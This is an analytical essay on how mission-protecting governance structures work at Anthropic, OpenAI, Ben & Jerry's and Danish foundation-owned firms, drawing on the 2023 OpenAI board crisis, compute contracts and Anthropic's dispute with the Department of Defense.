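The best argument for the structure is that a bidder who bought every Class A share still could not elect any directors. Anthropic's founders can elect only three of the seven directors by themselves, whereas at Meta, a founder with a majority of the votes can elect the whole board. The founders' special share also ends when most of them have left, while the trust's share has no end date, so control should eventually pass to people with no financial interest in the company.

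That could take decades, and the most dangerous decisions about AI may come much sooner. Until then, the trust is financially disinterested but the founders are not. The Class F share pays nothing, but each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected in October, each founder's Class A shares were worth roughly $21 billion. The founders' pledges to give most of it away reduce their personal interest in a higher share price, but don't remove it.

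In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped" to be stewards of the mission. This may be true, since they designed the trust and agreed to limits that few founders accept. But the mission then depends mainly on their character for as long as they stay. The trust would matter most if their judgment failed, and it would then need the support of the seventh director or the employees.

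Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust can't determine the everyday decisions of directors or managers. If trustees disagree with a decision, they have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority. According to the prospectus, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic always meant the trust for rare, extreme events. But releasing a dangerous model could be both an extreme event and an ordinary product decision, which managers may make in days. To stop a release, Anthropic's trustees would first have to change the board or persuade it, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt one directly.

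The trustees can at least choose directors who care about safety. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees in October came from AI safety research, which supports the point. Expertise in health, economics and national security helps in judging the effects of AI, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a model's safety tests were adequate. For that, the trustees must rely on independent advisers or on the company they are checking.

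Success is also hard to define. In the first version of its charter, from 2021, Anthropic promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Later versions refer to the long-term benefit of humanity. Almost any useful product could satisfy either wording. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic sets itself five goals that are more specific, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law, but the company chose these goals and assesses its own progress. Many of the achievements Daniela Amodei lists in the foreword, such as faster reports on an Ebola outbreak and the discovery of more than 33,000 serious software flaws, are real benefits to the public. They also advertise Anthropic's models well, so they reveal little about what the company would do if benefiting the public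 were expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive.

Gadinis expects Anthropic's stock market listing itself to help, because a public company has to disclose more and answer more questions. He thinks this could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. The publication of the trust agreement is some evidence for his view. Anthropic had kept the agreement private since 2023, and on 7 October 2026 loops was still asking the company to publish it. It became public on 26 October, when Anthropic filed the documents for its listing.

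## Mission guardians in older companies

Anthropic's trust dates from 2023 and OpenAI's present structure from 2025, so neither has much of a record. Older companies have tried similar arrangements for longer. In 2000, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave a board of mission guardians power over parts of its business, and foundations in Denmark and Germany have controlled large companies for generations. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's failed badly, while many of the foundations have done well.

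### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and said it should serve both profits and people. They kept control through a special class of shares after the company went public in 1984. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the unusual terms Unilever accepted to complete the deal.

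Unilever became the only shareholder but got two of the eleven seats on the Ben & Jerry's board. The other nine went to independent directors, who elected one another and could be removed only by a majority of their group. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The board was responsible for the social mission, charitable giving and the "essential integrity" of the brand. It could block any use of the trademark that a majority reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity.

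For about twenty years the two sides kept their conflicts private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. In a complaint it later filed against Unilever, the board says that it objected because the closure would harm the local economy, and that Unilever then agreed to keep the factory open. If that account is accurate, guardians who answered to no investor changed an important business decision. The public still lacks this kind of evidence about Anthropic's trust.

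### The decision on sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it has occupied since 1967. Activists began pressing the board to end sales in the territories around 2014. In 2020 the board told managers to plan for this, and a revised licence excluded the territories, but Zinger kept selling there. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

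On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022, because selling in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values. The chief executive had added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement" without the board's agreement, and the board told NBC that the announcement didn't reflect its position.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued in the United States, and others filed class actions in Israel. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within days, and its chief executive announced his retirement the next year. It is uncertain how far the boycott contributed to the fall in value or the retirement. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and a headline that Fried and Reiter cite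 attributes the fall to commodity prices. Another links the chief executive's departure to a "debacle" involving the drug company GSK and to an activist investor's arrival.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring the local business to him, including rights to the brand in Hebrew and Arabic. Zinger, a licensee whose contract had been about to end, could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The board sued at once. It argued that the founders had insisted on explicit language in the merger agreement to protect the brand's integrity (Fortune, 2022).

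The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. They soon disagreed about which groups should get the money, and an arbitrator found Unilever's objections reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and censoring its statements on Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

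### How the guardians lost their seats

In December 2025 Unilever finished moving its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. A new nine-year limit on directors' service in Ben & Jerry's bylaws applied retroactively and disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January, and that the two who remained both had links to the parent company.

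The directors had relied on the merger agreement to protect them, but it gave them limited rights in court. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments. McQuiston's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reports that the charity had joined the case in March after its funding stopped.

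Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it also intended to replace the charity. The new directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*), so the company hasn't openly abandoned its mission. But Cohen said the appointments were improper and meant to undermine the mission's independence (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand (Fortune, 2026).

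The personal dispute also continues. Magnum has accused Mittal of abusive conduct and of creating a toxic culture, as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports that Mittal has sued, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving.

### Guardians who do too much

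Fried and Reiter accept that mission guardians can give way to investors, as critics usually fear, but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can measure profit and reward managers for it, but has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting society. It therefore frees guardians from investors' control and relies on their judgment, and nobody can replace them if that judgment is poor.

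Fried and Reiter use "double trouble" for the worst result, in which guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. At Ben & Jerry's, the board tried to end sales in the occupied territories and instead made them permanent. Their other case is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, the board gave in, and some of the researchers most concerned with safety later left to start rival companies.

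Both outcomes could also be explained by the guardians having too little power. Unilever could give away the Israeli business over the board's objections, and OpenAI's staff could make their board's decision unworkable. Guardians with more power might have cost investors even more, but they could have got what they wanted. Fried and Reiter acknowledge in a footnote that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. The cases are therefore better evidence that guardians misjudge their position than that independence defeats a mission. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, so its account of them should be read with some care.

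Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's arrangement less risky than OpenAI's, mainly because a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can remove its trust. They expect trustees who know this to avoid unreasonable decisions. They also point out that Anthropic's trustees may weigh profit in every decision, and that OpenAI's foundation has more control over its company and so more power to harm investors.

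This ranking concerns the danger of another meltdown. Fried and Reiter say that the removal clause also makes trustees more likely to do too little, and that they don't know whether OpenAI's stronger guardians are good for society. They doubt that shareholders would use the clause if humanity were really at risk. But guardians matter most when they see a danger that investors don't believe in, and those investors would feel free to remove them.

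### Foundations that own companies

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business and has no owners of its own. Typically, a founder irrevocably gives it shares in an existing company, along with a charter that requires it to keep the company going and sets out how the foundation should spend its income. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, find it striking that many successful companies have long been controlled by boards whose members are chosen by the board itself, can't be removed by anyone else, and aren't paid based on profit.

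A foundation can control a listed company without owning most of it if its shares carry extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The foundation owns 25 that carry ten votes each, and the public owns 75 that carry one vote each. The foundation then has 250 of the 325 votes, or 77 percent. The company could sell the public up to 174 more one-vote shares and the foundation would still have a majority.

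Some founders separate votes from profits more completely. The table is based on Fried and Reiter.

| Company | Who controls it | Who owns the rest or receives the profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company | The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which appoints most directors | The foundation and public shareholders |
| Carlsberg, a Danish brewer | A foundation | The foundation and public shareholders |
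| Bosch, a German engineering company | An industrial trust with 93 percent of the votes; the founder's descendants have the rest | A charitable foundation with about 94 percent of the equity and no votes |
| Hershey, an American chocolate maker | A charitable trust with about 80 percent of the votes | The trust, which supports a school, and public shareholders |
| Patagonia, an American clothing company | A purpose trust with all the voting shares | A nonprofit with all the other shares |

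Denmark supervises these foundations under a special law. The Danish Business Authority registers them, must approve changes to their charters, and can remove board members who seriously neglect their duties. A foundation's board therefore answers to a public body, even though no shareholder can dismiss it. Supervision is less uniform in Germany, where state authorities supervise ordinary foundations but not Bosch's, which is legally a limited company. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* also notes that supervision varies between countries.

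### What the Danish studies found

Denmark has enough of these companies for statistical comparisons. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with roughly 50,000 other companies a year.

| Measure | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30 percent | 10 percent |
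| Part of assets that owners' money pays for, not debt | 52 percent | 42 percent |
| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |

The survival gap is large, though smaller than the one Eric Ries has quoted and much smaller than Steen Thomsen suggests in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, where he says that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of company. Even so, the gap is larger than the effect of foundation ownership. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that founders usually donate companies that already exist, as the founder of Grundfos did. The survival estimates also don't adjust for size, and the foundation-owned companies were on average more than twenty times larger.

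Other comparisons in the study do allow for size, industry and profitability. Foundation-owned companies were less likely than others to close or merge, but not detectably less likely than companies with a family owner. The lower risk may come from having a committed owner, whether a foundation or a family.

The study found slightly lower turnover among top managers too. After adjusting for the number of managers and other differences, a foundation-owned company lost about 0.07 fewer top managers a year than other companies, or one fewer every fourteen years. The difference was less than half as large when compared with family-owned companies. The lower turnover also disappeared after a year of losses, when foundation-owned companies changed managers at least as readily as others, so their boards evidently do not let managers stay regardless of results.

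Foundation ownership doesn't seem to make companies less profitable. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that among Denmark's 300 largest companies, those owned by foundations did slightly better between 1982 and 1992 than those with private or public owners. In later comparisons, foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as listed Nordic companies, but took less risk and grew more slowly.

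*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, which covers 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, argues that a foundation judges its company more objectively when the two have distinct identities. At OpenAI, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so there is little distance between the two. The Danish research concerns oversight of profits, but people who supervise themselves will probably find it just as hard to judge objectively whether they are serving the mission.

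Profit and survival show that the model is workable, but not that a foundation makes a company serve the public. The best evidence on whether it does comes from a study of 28 countries, described by IE University, in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings partly reflect good policies and reporting, so they are an imperfect guide to what a company would give up to prevent harm. Some of the research also has sponsors with a stake in the results. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project the foundation funds on how foundations like itself contribute to business and society.

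### Patagonia

Patagonia adopted a similar structure in 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family owned the whole company. They gave all the voting shares to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and all the nonvoting shares to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit. The trust has the same basic legal form as Anthropic's, and the people who control the votes can't collect the profits.

Patagonia had no outside investors, so the Chouinards could do this without anyone else's consent, and nobody had bought shares expecting a return that the trust might later sacrifice. The family still guides the trust, the nonprofit and the company, so four years of apparent success are limited evidence of how the structure will work without them.

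### Whether there have been only three cases

Fried and Reiter claim that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined investors with self-appointed guardians who can override them for the sake of a mission. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg seem at first to be counterexamples, because each has public shareholders and a Danish foundation that controls it.

The claim also depends on people having understood from the start that the mission would conflict sharply with investors' interests. Hershey's trust needs dividends to support its school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four purposes. One is to give the business a stable basis, and the other three are to support medical research and other good causes, which also requires income from the company. Fried and Reiter conclude that these guardians want much the same thing as investors. They exclude Bosch and Patagonia because neither has outside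 investors of the usual kind.

The condition is sensible, since we can learn little from a foundation that depends on dividends about guardians who might have to stop a profitable product. But Fried and Reiter apply it unevenly. The founders of Ben & Jerry's believed that profit and purpose could go together, and Fried and Reiter say that nobody in 2000 would have imagined the later fight over Israel. Anthropic likewise expects its mission and profits to be compatible most of the time.

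Danish foundations can also hurt investors. If a bidder offered 40 percent more than the market price, most public shareholders would want to sell, but a foundation whose charter requires it to keep the company would refuse. Conflict between guardians and investors is therefore a matter of degree, and guardians who can override investors are much more common than Fried and Reiter's count implies.

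A narrower version of their claim is better supported. None of these older companies is an example of self-appointed guardians who repeatedly imposed large costs on outside investors for the public's benefit and lasted for decades. The Danish record can't supply an example either, but three cases, one of them only three years old, are too few to show that such guardians usually fail.

### Why the foundations lasted

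The need for capital is probably the most important difference. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) explains that foundation-owned companies may run short of capital, and so grow more slowly, if they can't sell shares to the public. A profitable brewer can accept slower growth, but an AI company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing capacity can't. Extra votes or guaranteed board seats can protect the guardians' legal control no matter how many shares the company sells, but the company must still keep investors willing to buy more.

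Founders also chose which companies to give to foundations, and those businesses were often already proven, so some of the foundations' success would probably have happened under other owners. By contrast, Ben & Jerry's got its guardians after its share price had fallen by half, and OpenAI and Anthropic adopted theirs before they had steady profits.

A narrow mission makes guardians easier to judge. Anyone can see whether a company still exists and pays for research, but people can disagree indefinitely about what benefits humanity. Still, narrow wording doesn't settle every dispute. Ben & Jerry's had eleven listed social priorities, none of them about Israel, and its articles called its mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter conclude that the board went beyond its remit. The board disagreed, and no public body was responsible for settling the question.

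Danish foundations have an outside supervisor, and the attorneys general supervise OpenAI's foundation. Anthropic's trust, like the Ben & Jerry's board, depends on private agreements that the parties must enforce themselves. A supervisor can act against guardians who neglect or exceed their duties, without giving investors the power to dismiss guardians for costing them money. Supervision doesn't guarantee good decisions, however. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a generally favourable review of research from several countries, warns that good governance "cannot be taken for granted".

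The division of power matters too. The Ben & Jerry's board controlled the brand's values while Unilever controlled its money and staff, so each could obstruct the other. A Danish foundation that chooses most of a company's directors can replace managers who resist it. OpenAI's foundation has similar legal power. Anthropic's trust shares power with the founders. They are much more sympathetic to the trust's purpose than Unilever was to the board's, but they could still come to oppose it.

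## Pressure from suppliers, staff and governments

An advanced AI company depends on a few suppliers of computing capacity and on researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire, so it can't replace them as easily as a brewer can usually replace a supplier or a manager. Even a board with full legal control can't make researchers come to work or make a cloud company rent out its computers. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in November 2023.

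### The crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members: Sam Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Investors had no seats or votes, so any four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day.

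Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. Some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, according to Weiss. Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had sided with Altman, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there.

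On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join that team unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Murati and Sutskever both signed, though Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. He now said he regretted it.

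Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The other three directors who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats. Elon Musk later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had picked the new directors himself, with Microsoft's approval.

### Which threat worked

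Microsoft could have done great damage by cutting off OpenAI's access to computers, but it publicly said it would keep supporting the company. The threat of nearly all the staff leaving defeated the board, and Microsoft's job offer made that threat believable. Employees who resigned would otherwise have risked ending up alone and out of work, but the offer let them move together, under the same managers, to a company that already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The offer would have achieved little without the staff's letter, because the board could have survived losing two executives.

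Money gave the staff another reason to sign. The dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares, which closed the following February at an $80 billion valuation. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the early 2023 price would sell for about $2.8 million in that deal. But employees who moved to Microsoft might also have lost that money, so someone who cared only about the sale had a reason to sign the letter but not to leave. Nobody knows how many would have left, and the directors would have had to risk the whole company on most of them staying.

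### What a better-prepared board could have done

An outside law firm gave OpenAI's new board its findings on the dismissal in March 2024. According to Stokel-Walker, the lawyers attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or any warning to important partners, and hadn't expected to destabilize the company.

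The directors could have prepared much better without any new legal powers. They could have commissioned the inquiry before the dismissal, which would have given them evidence to show the staff on the first day. They could have found an interim chief executive who agreed with the decision. They could also have promised at once that the share sale would go ahead and asked the investors leading it to confirm this.

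Warning Microsoft earlier would have been riskier, because Microsoft might have told Altman. A contract that stopped Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff would have been more useful in theory, but courts might not have enforced it. California law strongly protects employees' freedom to change jobs, and agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff can break antitrust law. The board's best chance was therefore to persuade employees that it was right. That would have been hard, since many of them admired Altman, but the board barely tried.

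### Weiss on informal control

Weiss argues that formal powers such as board seats and vetoes only partly determine who controls a startup. Investors who provide money in stages can refuse the next payment, and other investors will then wonder what is wrong. Large technology companies can withhold computing capacity and data. A company may not survive losing its founders' knowledge and reputations. Weiss therefore suggests asking which of these parties the company could least do without.

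His worked example shows why even perfectly well-meaning guardians may give in. A young company has one product and one investor. The guardian in control cares only about the product's net value to society, which a safety feature would raise by 10. The investor threatens to stop all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, society gets no value from the product.

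| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | What a guardian free from pressure does | What the guardian does under pressure | Loss to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing (0) | Releases nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases (5) | Lets the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases (15) | Releases without the feature (5) | 10 |

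The pressure does the most harm in the last row, where the product is worth having even without the feature. The guardian gives in there because a less safe product is still better than none. Only a guardian who refused all avoidable risk would resist the pressure, and Weiss thinks that would also harm society.

OpenAI's directors were in a worse position than this guardian. If they had refused to reinstate Altman, the staff could have rebuilt their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. If the directors valued that outcome at −10 and Altman's return at −5, they would have been right to take him back even though they expected harm from it. The employees wrote that the board had told managers it would be consistent with the mission to let the company be destroyed. That could be true if the company simply closed, but not if its researchers carried on elsewhere with less oversight.

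The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. An investor who closes a promising company loses money too, so it might sometimes back down if a guardian refused. Microsoft's position was strong because it would have gained most of OpenAI's staff. A supplier's or investor's power depends partly on what it would have left after breaking with the company.

### Whether outside guardians know enough

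Guardians with no shares in a company have less reason to endanger the public for money, but Weiss warns that they may misjudge the danger. Founders have worked on the technology for years, while outside directors see it a few times a quarter. If founders correctly report that a feature is safe, guardians who don't understand it may suspect a financial motive and block it. They are less likely to wrongly dismiss founders' warnings against releasing their own product, since they have no reason to doubt them.

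How much this matters depends on the product. Everyone can see what would happen if an AI system that controls nuclear missiles disobeyed its operators, but judging how likely that is takes technical skill. A program that chooses music is easier to understand, but its effects on culture are harder to foresee, and an outsider with a background in public policy might judge those effects better than the founder.

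Weiss's argument is strongest for a new startup whose founders write much of the code. At a company with thousands of employees, the chief executive also relies on researchers' reports, and guardians can question the same researchers or hire their own experts. The argument also assumes that founders tell the guardians what they know. If Altman misled OpenAI's directors, as some of them have testified, more technical training would have helped only if it let them notice what he left out.

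### Anthropic's computing bills

By late 2026, Anthropic had far larger obligations to its suppliers than OpenAI had in 2023. Its contracts with three cloud companies require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the amounts from the November version of the prospectus, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the contracts' end dates.

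| Supplier | Minimum payment | Contract runs until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

If Anthropic paid these sums evenly from November 2026, they would come to about $37 billion a year, more than twice its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can end each of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

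Anthropic has committed to minimum payments for compute, but *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Suppose it delayed a model for safety reasons and half a year's revenue fell from $16 billion to $13 billion. The minimum payments would stay the same, so Anthropic would have to cover most of the missing $3 billion by cutting research or wages or by drawing on savings. This could influence its decisions even if nobody threatened it. The money from its stock market listing would easily cover a short delay, but not one lasting several years.

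Some of the suppliers' financing also depends on growth. In March 2026, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion on request, subject partly to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. About $10 billion remained after Google bought shares in November. Google can defer money tied to the targets if Anthropic misses them, which is when Anthropic would probably need it most. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far, but Rijo found that it had blacked out the figures in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would put the money at risk.

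Amazon promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as debt at 9 percent interest, or 13 percent on debt that Anthropic takes on while in breach. These terms reward Anthropic for using more computing capacity and make financial trouble more expensive.

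### Suppliers with shares but no votes

After the listing, Amazon's nonvoting shares came to 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google's to 13.4 percent, according to Zinner. Of the seven technology companies that bought such shares in November, five already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Nonvoting shares stop suppliers from taking over the board or joining other shareholders to change the company's structure. Such shares would not have helped OpenAI in 2023, because Microsoft already had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, though no evidence has emerged that a supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

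Owning shares in Anthropic also affects what suppliers want. Amazon would receive its $110 billion in fixed minimum payments whether Anthropic was cautious or reckless, provided that Anthropic stayed solvent. But if Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion and a delay cut its value by 5 percent, Amazon's stake would lose about $11 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so they gain from new releases both as shareholders and as resellers, whether or not their shares carry votes.

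Having several suppliers protects Anthropic more than denying them voting rights does. Its models are available on all three of the largest cloud platforms, although Anthropic still describes Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose a major customer and reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic. Amazon would have little to gain from doing so, while Google would have more because it could use the freed capacity for its own competing models.

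Anthropic's most vulnerable supply arrangement may be its contract with SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it has been delivered. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could use this right to cut its spending, but Elon Musk could also use it to withdraw capacity from a competitor.

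### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a court's account of what followed. In January 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

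President Trump and Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that its AI model, Claude, was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them for defence work.

On the evening the deadline expired, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the department's classified networks under a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Altman said that OpenAI also opposed domestic mass surveillance and wanted humans to remain responsible for the use of force, and that the contract reflected both principles. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. The two companies professed similar limits, but Anthropic insisted on its own prohibitions, while OpenAI accepted a contract that relied more on existing law.

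### Conviction or structure

Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" explains the difference. OpenAI did not visibly resist, despite having more elaborate arrangements for protecting its mission than Anthropic, whose leader was willing to risk the company. The timing supports this view. Anthropic's trust had gained the right to elect a majority of the board only that month, and its fourth director didn't arrive until April, so a trust-elected majority can't explain the refusal.

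The counter-argument, in line with Eric Ries's view of Anthropic, is that a chief executive's conviction is of little use if investors can dismiss him. If venture investors had controlled the board and feared losing every customer with a military contract, they could have told Amodei to sign or replaced him with someone who would. Venture investors had no such control at Anthropic, and its status as a public benefit corporation gave the directors a lawful reason to refuse even if shareholders lost money.

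This is plausible, but it relies on a clash that may never have been close. Evidence that important investors wanted to overrule Amodei and couldn't would make it much stronger. Ordinary directors could also have defended the refusal as good business. The contract was small beside Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and a reputation for keeping its word might attract staff and customers. However, the danger looked much greater in February than it does in hindsight.

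OpenAI's choice shows that protection from investors isn't enough. Its foundation could have appointed directors who would refuse the department's terms, and investors couldn't have removed the whole board in response, but Altman still signed. A structure that protects leaders from investors protects them whatever they decide, so Goldblatt is right that the leaders' views decided what each company did. It is harder to say whether Amodei also needed that protection. Google had no trust or nonprofit in control when it dropped a military AI project in 2018 after its employees protested, but its founders had a majority of the votes, so they were protected too.

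No company structure offers much protection against the government, as Goldblatt acknowledges. Hegseth at first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts, so Anthropic could have lost much of its computing capacity under that ban. The formal decision in March was far narrower.

Anthropic turned to the courts, with mixed results. In August, a federal judge in California called the department's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the part of the action that relied on a separate law. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot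 Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes appeals judge Gregory Katsas's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. If that reasoning stands, any company that commits itself more convincingly to limits on the use of its technology gives the government stronger grounds for excluding it.

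## Whether different structures lead to different conduct

In the Pentagon dispute, two AI companies faced nearly the same demand and answered differently. But this was one decision, and a fair test of company structures needs more companies and more kinds of conduct. Lévesque attempts this in the report published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies.

### Lévesque's comparison

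Lévesque compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. They make a useful comparison because they have very different structures but similar missions, which all start from the idea that AI matters too much to society to be left to purely corporate incentives. If structure decided conduct, the three should behave differently when money and mission conflict, and Google DeepMind, as part of an ordinary corporation, should do the least for its mission. But Lévesque finds that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market".

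The explanation is that training and running AI models is so expensive that companies must keep raising money, whatever their charters contain. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Lévesque doubts that any of the three has the right incentives to put humanity first when that would hurt its finances.

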